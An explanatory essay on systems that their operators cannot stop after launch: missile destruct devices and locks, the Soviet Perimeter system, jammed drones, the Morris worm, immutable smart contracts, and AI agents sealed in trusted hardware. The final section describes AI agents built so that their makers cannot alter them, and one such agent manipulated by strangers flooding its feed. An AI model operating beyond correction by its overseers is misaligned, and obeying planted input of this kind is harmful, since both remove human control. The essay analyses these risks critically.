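Retired submarine commanders told Frankel that they disliked the destruct device mainly because it would make weapons more complicated and less reliable. If it accidentally destroyed one missile in 200, a force of 400 would lose two, which would make no difference to deterrence. A design fault shared by the whole force would be far more serious, but the Air Force could look for one by using the same equipment on test flights. The commanders objected even more strongly to locks that could prevent them from firing. Frankel therefore thought the Navy might accept the device more readily than locks, since it acts only after the commander has fired.

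Some critics feared that leaders who could recall missiles would "play chicken", launching them as a threat and hoping the other side would back down. Frankel replied that forty years of nuclear history made this seem unlikely. But leaders in those years could not recall missiles, so their caution is weak evidence of how they would have acted if they could. Frankel also argued that a recall would make launch on warning more credible, and so a better deterrent, because leaders would have an extra 20 minutes to check the warning. That argument works only if being able to recall missiles would make leaders more willing to launch them.

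How much this matters depends on how well the recall works. Suppose it prevents disaster in a proportion r of mistaken launches but makes such launches k times as frequent. The total risk falls only if k(1 − r) is less than 1. If r is 0.9, the recall increases the risk only when mistaken launches become more than ten times as frequent, but if r is 0.5, they need only more than double. A recall that works technically may still fail to prevent a war, because the other side will see the missiles within minutes and may fire its own before it learns that the Americans have destroyed theirs. The value of r therefore depends largely on whether the two governments can talk to each other and believe what they hear, which is why Frankel wanted a hotline built into the system.

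### Locks before launch

Most of the effort to control nuclear weapons has gone into preventing a launch. A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a weapon from working until someone enters the right code. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, where an ally's forces or a renegade officer might otherwise have used one. The earliest were little more than combination locks with three or four digits. Later types accept twelve digits and disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts.

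If no code is sent, a locked weapon stays inert, but a missile in flight with a destruct device continues to its target. A lock therefore makes it very unlikely that an attempt to stop a weapon before launch will fail. Opponents of locks in the armed forces worried that the weapons would be unusable when needed, because a lock might malfunction in a crisis or an enemy might kill everyone who knew the code.

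Strategic Air Command apparently defeated a lock against unauthorised use to avoid being locked out itself. According to Blair, it set the code for the Minuteman force to eight zeros so that nobody could be without it, and launch crews checked until 1977 that the dials still showed zeros. The Air Force told Congress that a code of eight zeros had never been used to enable a Minuteman. That does not quite contradict Blair, since the Air Force has never launched a Minuteman in war.

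The Navy was the last service to adopt coded locks. Its submarine missiles relied on rules and on several people acting together until the late 1990s, when, according to Berghofer, the Navy added coded control devices to Trident. When American officials considered sharing the lock technology with Pakistan, the Pakistanis feared that it would contain a hidden kill switch.

In 2024 von Hippel and Matthew Costlow, an analyst at the National Institute for Public Policy, disagreed about how well the existing safeguards work. Von Hippel had written that any of five underground control centres, or an aircraft, can launch each Minuteman, but that "not a single system" exists to deal with a mistaken or unauthorised launch. Costlow (2024), in *A Challenge to Von Hippel's Essay on ICBMs*, objected that each centre can also send an order that inhibits a launch. Crews also have manual locks and safety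 pins, and the Air Force has its own experts study how a missile could be launched without permission.

Von Hippel answered that the danger at issue was a launch the president authorises by mistake, with less than ten minutes to decide, rather than an unauthorised launch. Costlow was right to correct the original sentence, which did mention unauthorised launches, but the safeguards Costlow lists do little to prevent a mistaken one. Codes and locks confirm that an order comes from the president, which is also true of an order given in response to a false alarm. An inhibit order could help if somebody discovered the mistake before the missile left its silo, but not afterwards.

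### The Soviet Perimeter system

While the Americans worried about an enemy stopping their missiles in flight, Soviet planners worried that an attack on Moscow might kill everyone able to order retaliation. They built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, which entered service in January 1985. Its best-documented part is a rocket that carries a radio transmitter instead of a warhead. The rocket broadcasts launch orders to the missile forces as it flies over the country, so the orders can get through even if ordinary communication lines are destroyed.

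Valery Yarynich, one of Perimeter's developers, described the steps that lead to that launch. The system stays mostly dormant until a senior official switches it on in a crisis. It then monitors seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it finds them, it checks whether it still has a link to the General Staff. If the link works and no further signs of attack appear for a certain time, probably between fifteen minutes and an hour, the system shuts down on the assumption that the country's leaders are alive. If the link is dead, it passes the authority to launch to the officers on duty in a deep bunker.

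Perimeter therefore responds to a broken link in the opposite way from the 1958 bomber procedure, under which bombers turned back if they received no order. Once Perimeter is switched on and has detected explosions, losing contact with the General Staff removes the leaders' ability to prevent a launch, and only the people in the bunker can still refuse. This serves its purpose of making it very hard for an attacker to prevent retaliation by killing the leadership. But a communications failure at the wrong moment, together with a false sensor reading, could leave the decision to a few officers with almost no information.

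Yarynich argued that Perimeter made a mistaken war less likely. A Soviet leader who received an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait, confident that retaliation would follow even if Moscow was destroyed. Without it, the leader would have had to choose between firing at once and perhaps never being able to fire. This serious argument resembles Frankel's case for a recall, since both systems give a leader time to find out whether a warning is true. Frankel's system gives that time only after launch, when a mistake is much harder to correct. Perimeter lets the leader wait before launching, but only a leader who trusts it will do so.

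Accounts conflict on how automatic Perimeter is. Some former Soviet officials described a fully automatic system, while others said the leadership had rejected that idea as too dangerous. More recent sources mostly agree that people in the bunker make the final decision. In 2016 RAND, an American research institute, wrote that Perimeter allowed a launch without oversight or real-time commands from national leaders, and named a false indication from it as one of three paths to accidental nuclear war. The commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that the system was still operational. In the summer of 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, alluded to it online in a quarrel with President Trump, who said on 1 August that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to new positions in response.

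### Policy in 2025 and 2026

Politicians have revived the idea of a destruct device several times. StrategyPage (2001) reported that Sam Nunn, a former US senator, wanted the United States, Russia and other countries to fit destruct devices to their missiles, so that a government could destroy one fired by a renegade colonel or by terrorists. Twenty years later, Nunn was co-chair of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit. *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World*, by Moniz and Nunn, called on the Biden administration to re-examine destruct devices as part of a review of the safeguards on American nuclear weapons.

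NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review* recounts an earlier US review, in the early 1990s, in which an independent committee under the diplomat Jeane Kirkpatrick examined nuclear command and control. Its task, as Berghofer quotes it, was to assess both protection against unauthorised use and the "timely, reliable execution" of an authorised order. The coded devices on Trident were one result. Congress ordered a second review in the defence act for 2022, citing new threats from cyberattacks, space and information warfare.

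Accounts of what happened next conflict. NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* states that the second review ended in 2024 and that Congress was briefed. Berghofer, writing in October 2025, says the review was completed shortly before President Trump took office that January and assumes that Congress had not yet been briefed. At the time of Berghofer's writing, the new administration had not publicly commented on the findings or what it would do with them. Neither account indicates whether the reviewers considered destroying missiles after launch.

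Other nuclear powers have disclosed even less. Of the nine countries with nuclear weapons, only the United States is known to have carried out a comprehensive review. France describes its controls in its defence code and reports on them to parliament, but tends to avoid the term "fail-safe" because it considers its system unique. Britain's parliament has discussed the subject once in recent years, after a question from Lord Browne, a former defence secretary. NTI has held workshops with officials and experts from Britain, France, China, India and Pakistan. In 2026 it called for new reviews in every nuclear-armed country because AI is entering nuclear systems. Its example measures are coded locks, physical safety switches and the rule that no one person can launch a weapon, all of which work before launch.

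Allen and Levin want an abort link in Sentinel, the missile due to replace the Minuteman III from around 2030. Frankel expected the main costs of a destruct system to be the satellites and the changes to the part of the missile that carries the warhead. Those changes should be cheaper to make on a missile still in development than on one already in its silo.

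## Military drones that keep going when the radio link is jammed

An operator can usually call off a drone's attack by radio. The same link carries the steering commands, so an enemy who jams it can often stop the drone. Engineers respond by building drones that depend less on the link. However, a drone that can finish an attack without hearing from its operator will also finish one that the operator wants to cancel if jamming blocks the order.

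### Why the link fails near the target

Jamming means transmitting noise on the frequencies a drone uses so that its receiver cannot pick out the operator's signal. Spoofing means sending a forged signal that the drone accepts as genuine. The forgery may imitate the operator's commands or the satellite signals the drone uses to work out its position.

Cryptographic signatures can let a drone reject forged commands, as they could for train brakes, but they don't help when jamming blocks a real one. An army can therefore make false stops rare and still be unable to get a genuine stop order through.

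Distance favours the jammer. In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance it travels. If the operator transmits with power Pₒ from a distance dₒ, and the jammer with power Pⱼ from a distance dⱼ, the jammer's signal at the drone is stronger than the operator's by a factor of

(Pⱼ / Pₒ) × (dₒ / dⱼ)².

Suppose the operator and the jammer transmit with the same power, and the jammer is beside a target ten kilometres from the operator. Halfway there, the drone receives the two signals equally strongly. After nine kilometres, the jammer's signal is 81 times as strong. Directional antennas and radios that hop rapidly between frequencies help the operator, but the ratio still worsens as the drone approaches. Hills and buildings may also block the operator's signal when the drone descends. The link is therefore most likely to fail in the last seconds before impact, when the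 operator has the clearest view of the target and may see a reason to call off the attack.

### What a drone can do after losing contact

Designers have to decide in advance what a drone will do when it loses its connection to the operator, known as lost link, and every option has a drawback.

| Behaviour on lost link | What the enemy gains by jamming | What the operator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | An end to the mission, and perhaps a drone to follow back to its launch site | The mission |
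| Loiter | A drone circling in a predictable place | Time, and eventually the drone if contact does not return |
| Land at once | Possibly an intact drone to study | The drone and its secrets |
| Destroy itself | One drone fewer to face | The drone, and any chance of regaining control |
| Carry on | Nothing | The ability to call off the attack |

Some procedures combine these. A drone may circle at a holding point in case the link comes back, then fly somewhere it can land safely.

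A drone can return to base only if it knows where its base is. In 2011 Iran captured an American RQ-170 stealth drone. An Iranian engineer told the *Christian Science Monitor* that Iran had jammed the control link, which made the drone head home, and then fed it false satellite navigation signals so that it landed in Iran. American officials blamed a malfunction, so the case doesn't prove that this method worked. Still, a designer who chooses automatic return has to protect the navigation signal as well as the control link.

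A self-destruct mechanism keeps a drone out of enemy hands, but operators can also trigger it by mistake. Christian Fighter Pilot, a blog, repeats news reports of a Pentagon test in which an operator's headset wire pressed the spacebar and set off the self-destruct mechanism of a Fire Scout, an unmanned Navy helicopter. The story is weak evidence because, according to the blog, the same articles also denied that a single button could do this.

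Continuing the mission is the only option in the table that gives a jammer no benefit, which is why it appeals to an army whose drones face jamming every day.

### The Fire Scout near Washington

On 2 August 2010 another Fire Scout was about 75 minutes into a test flight in Maryland when its ground operators lost the control link. According to AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*, a Navy commander said a program should have made it return to the airfield immediately. sUAS News' *Fire Scout to resume flying at Yuma* (2010) reports that it instead flew about 23 miles north-northwest and entered the restricted airspace around Washington.

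Defense Update's *Runaway FireScout Roams over Washington* (2010) reports that the aircraft was out of control for about 20 minutes and that the operators turned it back about 40 miles from the capital. At roughly 70 miles an hour, it could have reached the city in another 35 minutes. The operators regained control by switching to a second ground station, and the aircraft landed undamaged.

Nobody had jammed the link. The Navy told FlightGlobal that a software anomaly had let the aircraft depart from its programmed behaviour. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) adds that an unfortunate action by a user contributed. The Navy planned to resume testing at that airfield only after engineers had validated new software.

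A lost-link procedure is in effect an order that the operator gives before take-off, for the drone to follow when no other order can reach it. On this Fire Scout flight, the procedure failed when the crew lost contact. Engadget's *MQ-8 Fire Scout UAV resists its human oppressors, joyrides over Washington DC* (2010) attributes the loss of contact to a software flaw. If that is right, the link and the lost-link procedure may have failed for the same reason.

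The second ground station worked because the aircraft could still receive commands. It would have helped much less if an enemy had been jamming the aircraft's receiver, because signals from a second transmitter on the same frequencies would have faced the same interference.

An operator who has lost the link to a drone can still stop it by force. Engadget mentions that the US Air Force had to take down one of its own Reaper drones in Afghanistan in September 2009. Force works even if the drone doesn't respond to commands, but it requires a weapon within range, and anything that makes a drone harder for an enemy to shoot down also makes it harder for its owner to shoot down.

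### Jammed drones in Ukraine

In the war in Ukraine, both armies use large numbers of first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into a target while watching video from the drone's camera. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence research institute, estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones of all kinds a month. In *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025), they reported that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the part of the front and the operators' skill. Jamming causes many of these failures, but so do faulty parts and pilots' mistakes. The drones are evidently worth using even though most of them miss, since the same report attributed 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment to tactical drones.

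One response to jamming is onboard terminal guidance. The pilot flies the drone towards the target and marks it on screen. A computer on the drone then tracks the target in the video and steers towards it, so the drone no longer needs the radio link for the last stretch. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American research institute, estimated in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army would use one or two drones for each hit instead of nearly seven. The estimate is broad and doesn't come from a controlled trial, but even half that improvement would give an army a strong reason to buy the equipment.

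Fibre-optic control protects the link instead of making the drone independent of it. The drone unwinds a hair-thin glass cable as it flies, and commands and video travel along it as light. Radio jammers cannot interfere with them, and there is no radio signal to trace back to the pilot. Russia began using such drones widely in 2024, and Ukraine followed.

The spool of cable adds weight, so the drone can carry fewer explosives or batteries. The cable can also snag on trees or break, and the pilot has to stay within its length of the target. Typical ranges in 2025 were about 10 to 20 kilometres, so fibre cannot replace radio for strikes hundreds of kilometres away. Within its range, though, the cable keeps outsiders away from the controls and keeps the operator connected, so this form of hardening makes an operator's attempt to stop the drone less likely to fail.

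Other weapons search for a target, as well as making the final approach, without an operator. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) discusses Russia's V2U, a munition that reportedly selects and attacks targets without a radio link.

### How late an operator can call off an attack

| Design | Last moment to call off the attack |
|---|---|
| Radio control | When the link fails, often shortly before impact |
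| Radio control with terminal guidance | When the link fails, or at target lock if the drone accepts no later orders |
| Fibre-optic control | Impact, unless the cable breaks |
| Independent search for targets, no link | Launch |

A radio-controlled drone that loses its link will often crash or miss, which makes an unwanted hit less likely. Terminal guidance removes that accidental protection. Designers could let the pilot cancel the attack while the link lasts, but heavy jamming may soon cut it.

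The longer the time between the operator's last look and the impact, the more likely the situation is to change. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last kilometre in 36 seconds. A civilian car can pull up beside a tank in that time, but usually nothing changes. A drone that searches an area for half an hour leaves far more time for change, and no person has looked at the target it chooses.

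Suppose jamming cuts off 60 drones with terminal guidance after their pilots have marked a target, and the pilots would have wanted to cancel 2 per cent of these attacks in the final seconds. If all 60 drones break off, the army loses about 59 attacks that it wanted and prevents about one that it did not. Because there are 49 wanted attacks for every unwanted one, breaking off is the better rule only if the harm of an unwanted attack is more than 49 times the value of a wanted one. That could well be true beside a hospital, but is unlikely for a tank in an empty field. If the drones search for their own targets and their operators would reject 20 per cent of the choices, the threshold falls to 4 times.

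This calculation supports different lost-link rules for different places and weapons. Its result depends on an army's own estimate of H, and armies at war may put a low value on harm to people on the other side.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on such weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which took effect on 25 January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous one engages only targets that an operator has selected. Terminal guidance counts as semi-autonomous as long as a person chooses the target. The directive does not apply to munitions that an operator guides by hand, and it gives wire-guided ones as an example, so it presumably excludes most fibre-optic FPV drones.

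A weapon under the directive must complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with its commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing. A drone in that position with a jammed link cannot get that input, so it would have to end the attack. But losing contact does not by itself trigger this rule, so a drone still inside its permitted time and area may carry on.

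These limits are useful because they work without a link, like timers that stop a machine when it loses contact. But an area limit is only as reliable as the drone's position data. An enemy who spoofs the satellite signals might make the drone treat a village outside the boundary as inside it. A time limit is harder to defeat because the drone can carry its own clock.

The 2012 version of the Department of Defense directive required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if communications failed, they would not select and attack new targets by themselves. The 2023 version has no such clause and mentions degraded communications and jamming only as possible causes of failure. The change is smaller than it looks, because a weapon that starts choosing its own targets when the link fails has an autonomous mode, and the 2023 version generally requires three senior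 officials to approve such a weapon before development and again before fielding. The Pentagon has in effect replaced an explicit design rule for one class of weapons with case-by-case approval by officials, though some systems are exempt, including some that defend bases and vehicles against sudden attacks.

The directive requires anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity in proportion to the harm that an unauthorised person could cause by interfering. It also requires clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate a system's functions. It incorporates a departmental ethical principle that calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. None of these provisions requires a radio channel that stays open until impact. The directive also says that minimising failures does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging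 targets.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The defence act for 2026 requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. The deadline for the update fell in early September, so the policy may already have changed. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the memorandum calls for AI systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable". These aims are compatible if engineers protect the controls as well as the weapon.

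A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Marine Corps veteran, wrote to the defence secretary to warn against rushing the revision of the autonomous weapons policy. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his argument that an enemy could deliberately manipulate hastily fielded weapons into harming allies or civilians, so that the host country would restrict American access to bases. The operator would then need a working way to stop the drone, because an attacker who wanted it to keep operating would have taken control of how it perceives its surroundings.

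CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole kill chain, the sequence from detecting a target to striking it, as a weapon system. A stop would then have to cover the software that assigns targets as well as the drones. Otherwise, after operators recalled one drone, the software could send another to the same target.

### The case for and against a recall channel

Soldiers have several reasons to see a recall channel as a weakness. If the drone needs a constant signal from its operator, a jammer can defeat it. If it accepts a recall order, a spy who obtains the code can turn it back. Radio transmissions can also reveal where the operator is. War on the Rocks, a defence magazine, argues that autonomous weapons are increasingly critical as American forces prepare to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. It also points out that people already fire many conventional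 weapons without continuously supervising them afterwards, and it argues that the important human judgement comes before release.

The comparison with existing weapons is fair for a drone that flies straight to a target its pilot has just marked, since an artillery crew cannot recall a shell either. The comparison is much weaker for a drone that spends half an hour looking for something to attack, because an artillery crew knows roughly where and when a shell will land.

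The objection about stolen codes is also weaker for drones than for nuclear missiles. If each drone has its own code, a thief who learns one code can turn back only one cheap aircraft, though a thief who copies the whole list could still turn back a large attack.

Much of the military argument applies only to drones that depend on a radio link. A drone could instead listen for a recall signal without transmitting, and carry on if it received none. Jamming would still block some recalls, but the drone would be no more vulnerable to jamming than one with no recall. The remaining drawbacks are the extra receiver, the work of managing recall codes and the risk that the codes are stolen. These seem modest for expensive, long-range drones, but an army might reasonably decide that they outweigh the benefit for a disposable drone that flies for ten minutes.

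One humanitarian reason to keep drones recallable is that circumstances change after launch. Soldiers may surrender, or civilians may enter a building that was empty. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or carry out an attack to cancel or suspend it if it becomes clear that the target is not a military one, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. The rule does not ban weapons that nobody can recall, such as artillery shells. But an operator who sees that an attack should stop and cannot recall the drone is unable to prevent the harm the rule is meant to prevent.

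Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the Pentagon's directive still lists many ways autonomous weapons can fail, including jamming, spoofing and decoys. A recall channel is useful against failures the designers did not foresee, if somebody is watching and the order gets through. The American government has argued in reply that automated targeting can strike more accurately and with less risk to civilians. Automated targeting may aim better, but an accurate weapon will also reliably hit a target its operator no longer wants to attack.

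Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on targets, time, area and scale, and human supervision that allows timely intervention and deactivation. Jamming would make that supervision difficult. An army could maintain it by using fibre-optic cable at short range, or by using such weapons only where it expects the radio link to hold.

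### The UN talks

Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. In 2023 the treaty's expert group agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation. A state can build these limits into a drone before launch, so the limits do not require a radio link for recalling it.

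In November 2026 a review conference in Geneva failed to open negotiations on a binding treaty. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The member states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", which Løvold says has no clear content or settled legal status. The expert group will keep drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the text should be legally binding, according to a Japanese news report, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

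## Programs their own authors could not stop, from the Morris worm to blockchain contracts

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer, and its author can lose control of it within hours. Unlike a drone that nobody can recall, a worm has no battery that will run out and stop it. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, lost control of his worm on the night of 2 November 1988, after releasing it onto an internet of about 60,000 computers. Since then some programmers have given up control on purpose, first over contracts on blockchains and more recently over AI agents.

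### The one-in-seven rule

Morris wanted to expose weak security with a program that would spread widely and go unnoticed, according to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit judgment that upheld his conviction. Several copies would slow a machine down and reveal the worm, so Morris had it check whether a machine already had a copy. Administrators could have exploited the check by programming their computers to answer "yes" falsely, so he made the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it received a "yes".

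Seeley's *A Tour of the Worm*, drawing on code that analysts reconstructed from the worm, describes a different mechanism. A new copy looked for an older one only after it was already running and had tried to infect another machine. If it found one, the two exchanged random numbers to decide which would quit. But one new copy in seven, chosen at random, skipped the exchange and became what Seeley calls "immortal".

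The court describes a worm that ignored one "yes" in seven, but in the code, one copy in seven never checked for other copies. The code is better evidence of how the program worked, and the court hardly needed that detail to decide two narrow points of statute. The court is the better source on Morris's motive because it had the trial record, whereas Seeley could only guess that the rule was a precaution against an older copy that had stopped responding. On either account, an administrator who planted a fake worm to kill the real ones would have missed some of them.

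Under the rule, a machine that received 70 copies would keep about ten that never quit, whereas the exchanges alone would eventually have left about one. Morris expected administrators to clear these copies out whenever they shut a computer down, typically every week or two, but he badly underestimated how often new ones would arrive.

The rule probably doesn't explain the whole overload. The worm reached the main computer science machine at the University of Utah at 8:49 p.m. Pacific time, and 77 minutes later the machine hit its limit of 100 active processes and became unusable. If all 100 processes had been immortal copies, about 700 copies would have had to arrive, one every seven seconds. Seeley points to other causes. A copy that lost the exchange kept working for some time before it quit, and new copies did not inherit the list of machines already infected, so they attacked the machine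 they had come from. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989) adds that the check often failed when several copies started within seconds of each other or when the machine was slow, and the copies involved then kept running. Overload therefore made a machine worse at getting rid of copies, which overloaded it further.

### Why Morris could not call it back

Morris had no way to send his worm a command to stop. *The Morris Worm* (Orman, 2003) notes that the copies received no information from one another and that the worm had no point of control. A command channel would have let Morris halt the worm, but an administrator who discovered the channel might also have used it to do so.

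Killing copies by hand was slow because the worm took the name of an ordinary program and changed its process number about every three minutes. At Utah, Jeff Forys killed the copies at 10:20 p.m. Twenty-one minutes later, reinfection had pushed the machine's load to 27, compared with 0.5 to 2 on a normal evening. Forys shut the machine down, but by 11:21 p.m. it was running again with a load of 37, even though he was still killing copies.

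Morris's only remaining option was to tell administrators how to protect their machines. He contacted a friend at Harvard, and at 3:34 a.m. Eastern time Andy Sudduth of Harvard posted an anonymous warning to a mailing list, with three steps for keeping the worm out. The Second Circuit says the message arrived too late because the network route was "clogged". According to Seeley, the staff of a mail gateway had shut it down to fight the worm, and the warning sat there for almost two days. Eichin and Rochlis put the delay at twenty hours, but the time stamps they reproduce from the message show about 47 hours, which supports Seeley.

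Many sites had cut off their email because the worm was spreading through a mail program. Eichin and Rochlis call this a serious mistake, since the worm had other ways in and advice on stopping it was being sent by email. The MIT Media Lab posted a notice that email would stay off until somebody found a cure and a way of "telling everyone how to do it without using email". Facebook's engineers had the same kind of circular dependency in 2021.

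The delay did some harm because Sudduth's message described how to close a hole in "finger", a service that gives information about a computer's users. A programmer at Berkeley worked out the same attack about four and a half hours later, but a colleague did not see the email reporting it for another twelve hours. Other defences did not require Morris's help, such as creating a folder called "sh" in the place where the worm assembled itself. The worm needed that name for its own program file, and Morris had not protected it against this simple obstacle.

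Morris could not stop the worm, but a Cornell commission concluded that he had made only "minimal efforts" to do so, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Gives Report on Computer Prank*. The Harvard Crimson's *Cornell Report Reviews Morris Computer Virus* adds that he told nobody in a position of responsibility. Morris declined to be interviewed, so the commission did not have his side of the story. Still, an earlier warning on the same mailing list had given a telephone number at Berkeley, where a team was already fighting the worm. A call would probably have got through, though Morris would have lost his anonymity. He later received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

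### Contracts that run on thousands of machines

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a record kept in identical copies on many computers. Ethereum, the best-known network for such contracts, has thousands of these computers. When someone sends a contract a request, each computer runs the program and checks the result against the others'. Users can therefore rely on the program without trusting any single operator, as Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) explain in *Trustless Autonomy*.

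It also makes the contract almost impossible to stop from outside. If an order had a 99.9 per cent chance of halting each of 5,000 machines, the chance of it halting all of them would be less than 1 per cent by the spare-copies formula. The machines also belong to strangers who have no duty to obey.

A programmer can build a stop into a blockchain contract. The contract stores an administrator's address and carries out certain commands only if they are signed with the matching secret key. A pause command sets a marker that the contract checks before every deposit or withdrawal. Because all the blockchain's computers run the same program on the same record, one signed order takes effect on all of them.

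An upgrade command is more powerful because it lets the administrator change the contract's rules. The contract that holds the money passes each request to a second contract containing the rules, and the administrator can replace that second contract. This allows mistakes to be repaired, but it also lets whoever holds the key write a rule that pays all the money to themselves.

The administrator permanently gives up control by replacing the stored address with one for which nobody has a key, usually a row of zeros.

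### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash, which Roman Storm, Roman Semenov and Alexey Pertsev launched on Ethereum in 2019, hides where money came from. A user deposits a fixed sum, such as 10 ether (Ethereum's currency), and keeps a secret number. Later, from a different account, the user submits a mathematical proof that they know the secret number for one of the deposits, without revealing which one. The contract checks the proof and pays out.

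At first the developers kept a key that let them replace the part that checks the proofs. In May 2020 they installed a final version, to which more than 1,100 people had contributed random numbers, and set the administrator's address to zero, which made the key useless. After that, a thief could not take the deposits by stealing the key, and the developers could not block a customer even if a government ordered them to.

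In August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash. It said people had used the service to launder more than $7 billion, including $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. The project's website went offline and use of the service fell sharply, but the contracts kept running.

Six users challenged the sanctions, and in November 2024 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit ruled in their favour in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The sanctions law lets the government block property in which a foreign person has an interest. The court reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that an owner can keep others out. Nobody could keep anyone out of these contracts, and a North Korean hacker could go on using them even under the sanctions, so the court held that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

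The ruling covered only the contracts that nobody could change. This may give programmers a perverse incentive to give up the power to stop a contract, because keeping it could leave the contract open to sanctions. Criminal courts have been harder on the programmers. In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced Pertsev to five years and four months for money laundering, and held that developers who wanted to be able to act against abuse should have built in the means. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion.

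### What a key can cost, and what its absence can cost

Developers who discard their keys have good reason to fear theft. In March 2022 North Korean hackers took about $620 million from Ronin, a service that moves money between blockchains, after gaining control of five of the nine keys that approved withdrawals. The company behind Ronin held four of them and still had an old permission that let it obtain a fifth signature. Nobody noticed the theft for six days, so a pause command would not have helped during that time.

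In February 2025 hackers took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, by tampering with the web page on which its staff approved transfers. Several people signed what looked like a routine payment but was an order to replace the rules of the contract that held the money. Requiring several signatures gave little protection because the signers all relied on the same false screen.

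Insiders can misuse a key too. In 2021, a day after the investment service Meerkat Finance launched, someone used the administrator's account to rewrite its contracts and remove about $31 million.

Tornado Cash's token holders could still vote to change some secondary parts of the project, and in May 2023 an attacker used a deceptive proposal to gain a majority of the votes. The attacker could take tokens that voters had locked up, but not the deposits in the main pools, because the developers had discarded the key that could change those pools.

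Contracts that nobody can stop quickly have also lost large sums. In 2016 an attacker exploited a mistake in The DAO, an investment fund run by a contract on Ethereum, and diverted ether worth about $50 million. Nobody could pause the contract. However, its rules locked the diverted money for about four weeks, and in that time most of the people running Ethereum's computers agreed to install new software that returned it. A minority refused and kept the old network going. A contract designed to be unchangeable can therefore still be overridden if enough of the people running the network cooperate. In 2021 a faulty update to Compound, a lending service, began giving about $80 million in tokens to the wrong users. Its developers had no pause command for those payments, and any repair needed about a week of voting and waiting.

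An unprotected stop command is dangerous in another way. In 2017 a user took control of a shared contract that its programmers had left without an owner, then triggered its self-destruct command. Hundreds of digital wallets depended on that contract, and about $150 million in ether has been stuck in them since.

Suppose a contract holds $100 million and has a 2 per cent chance each year of a fault that would let an attacker empty it. If a key holder could save half the money, the key saves $1 million a year on average. If thieves have a 1 per cent chance each year of stealing an upgrade key and taking everything, that key also costs $1 million a year on average, so keeping it is no better than discarding it. A key that can only pause the contract is much better, because a thief who steals it can delay withdrawals but cannot take the money. Its holder still has to act quickly, since many attacks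 are over in a single transaction.

### AI agents that nobody can alter

Some programmers want to give AI agents the same independence from their makers. Running a language model on a blockchain is impractical because every computer on the network would have to repeat its calculations, so these programmers use a trusted execution environment. This is a sealed part of a processor whose contents neither the machine's owner nor its operating system can read or alter. The chip also produces proof of which program is running inside. An agent running there can hold the only key to its own money.

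Hu and colleagues interviewed thirteen people who work on such agents and studied ten recorded talks. They found that the main motive was distrust of people. Investors in a new cryptocurrency fear that its creators will suddenly sell their holdings, which the creators cannot do if only the agent has the key. One developer described an agent whose makers could not get into its email or Twitter account. Another valued an agent that keeps carrying out a group's policy at 3 a.m., when no one is awake to sign a transaction. The researchers recruited interviewees from among known developers and through referrals, so the study is better evidence of why enthusiasts build these agents than of how well the agents work.

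Sealing the chip prevents people from changing the program, but the agent still has to read messages from outside. In Spore.fun, an experiment in which agents issue their own tokens and breed new agents, strangers without access to the chip flooded one agent's Twitter feed with posts about a token until the agent treated the token as its own. A developer locked out of the chip would have had no better way to correct the mistake than posting more messages, so the hardening would have hindered the developer more than the attackers.

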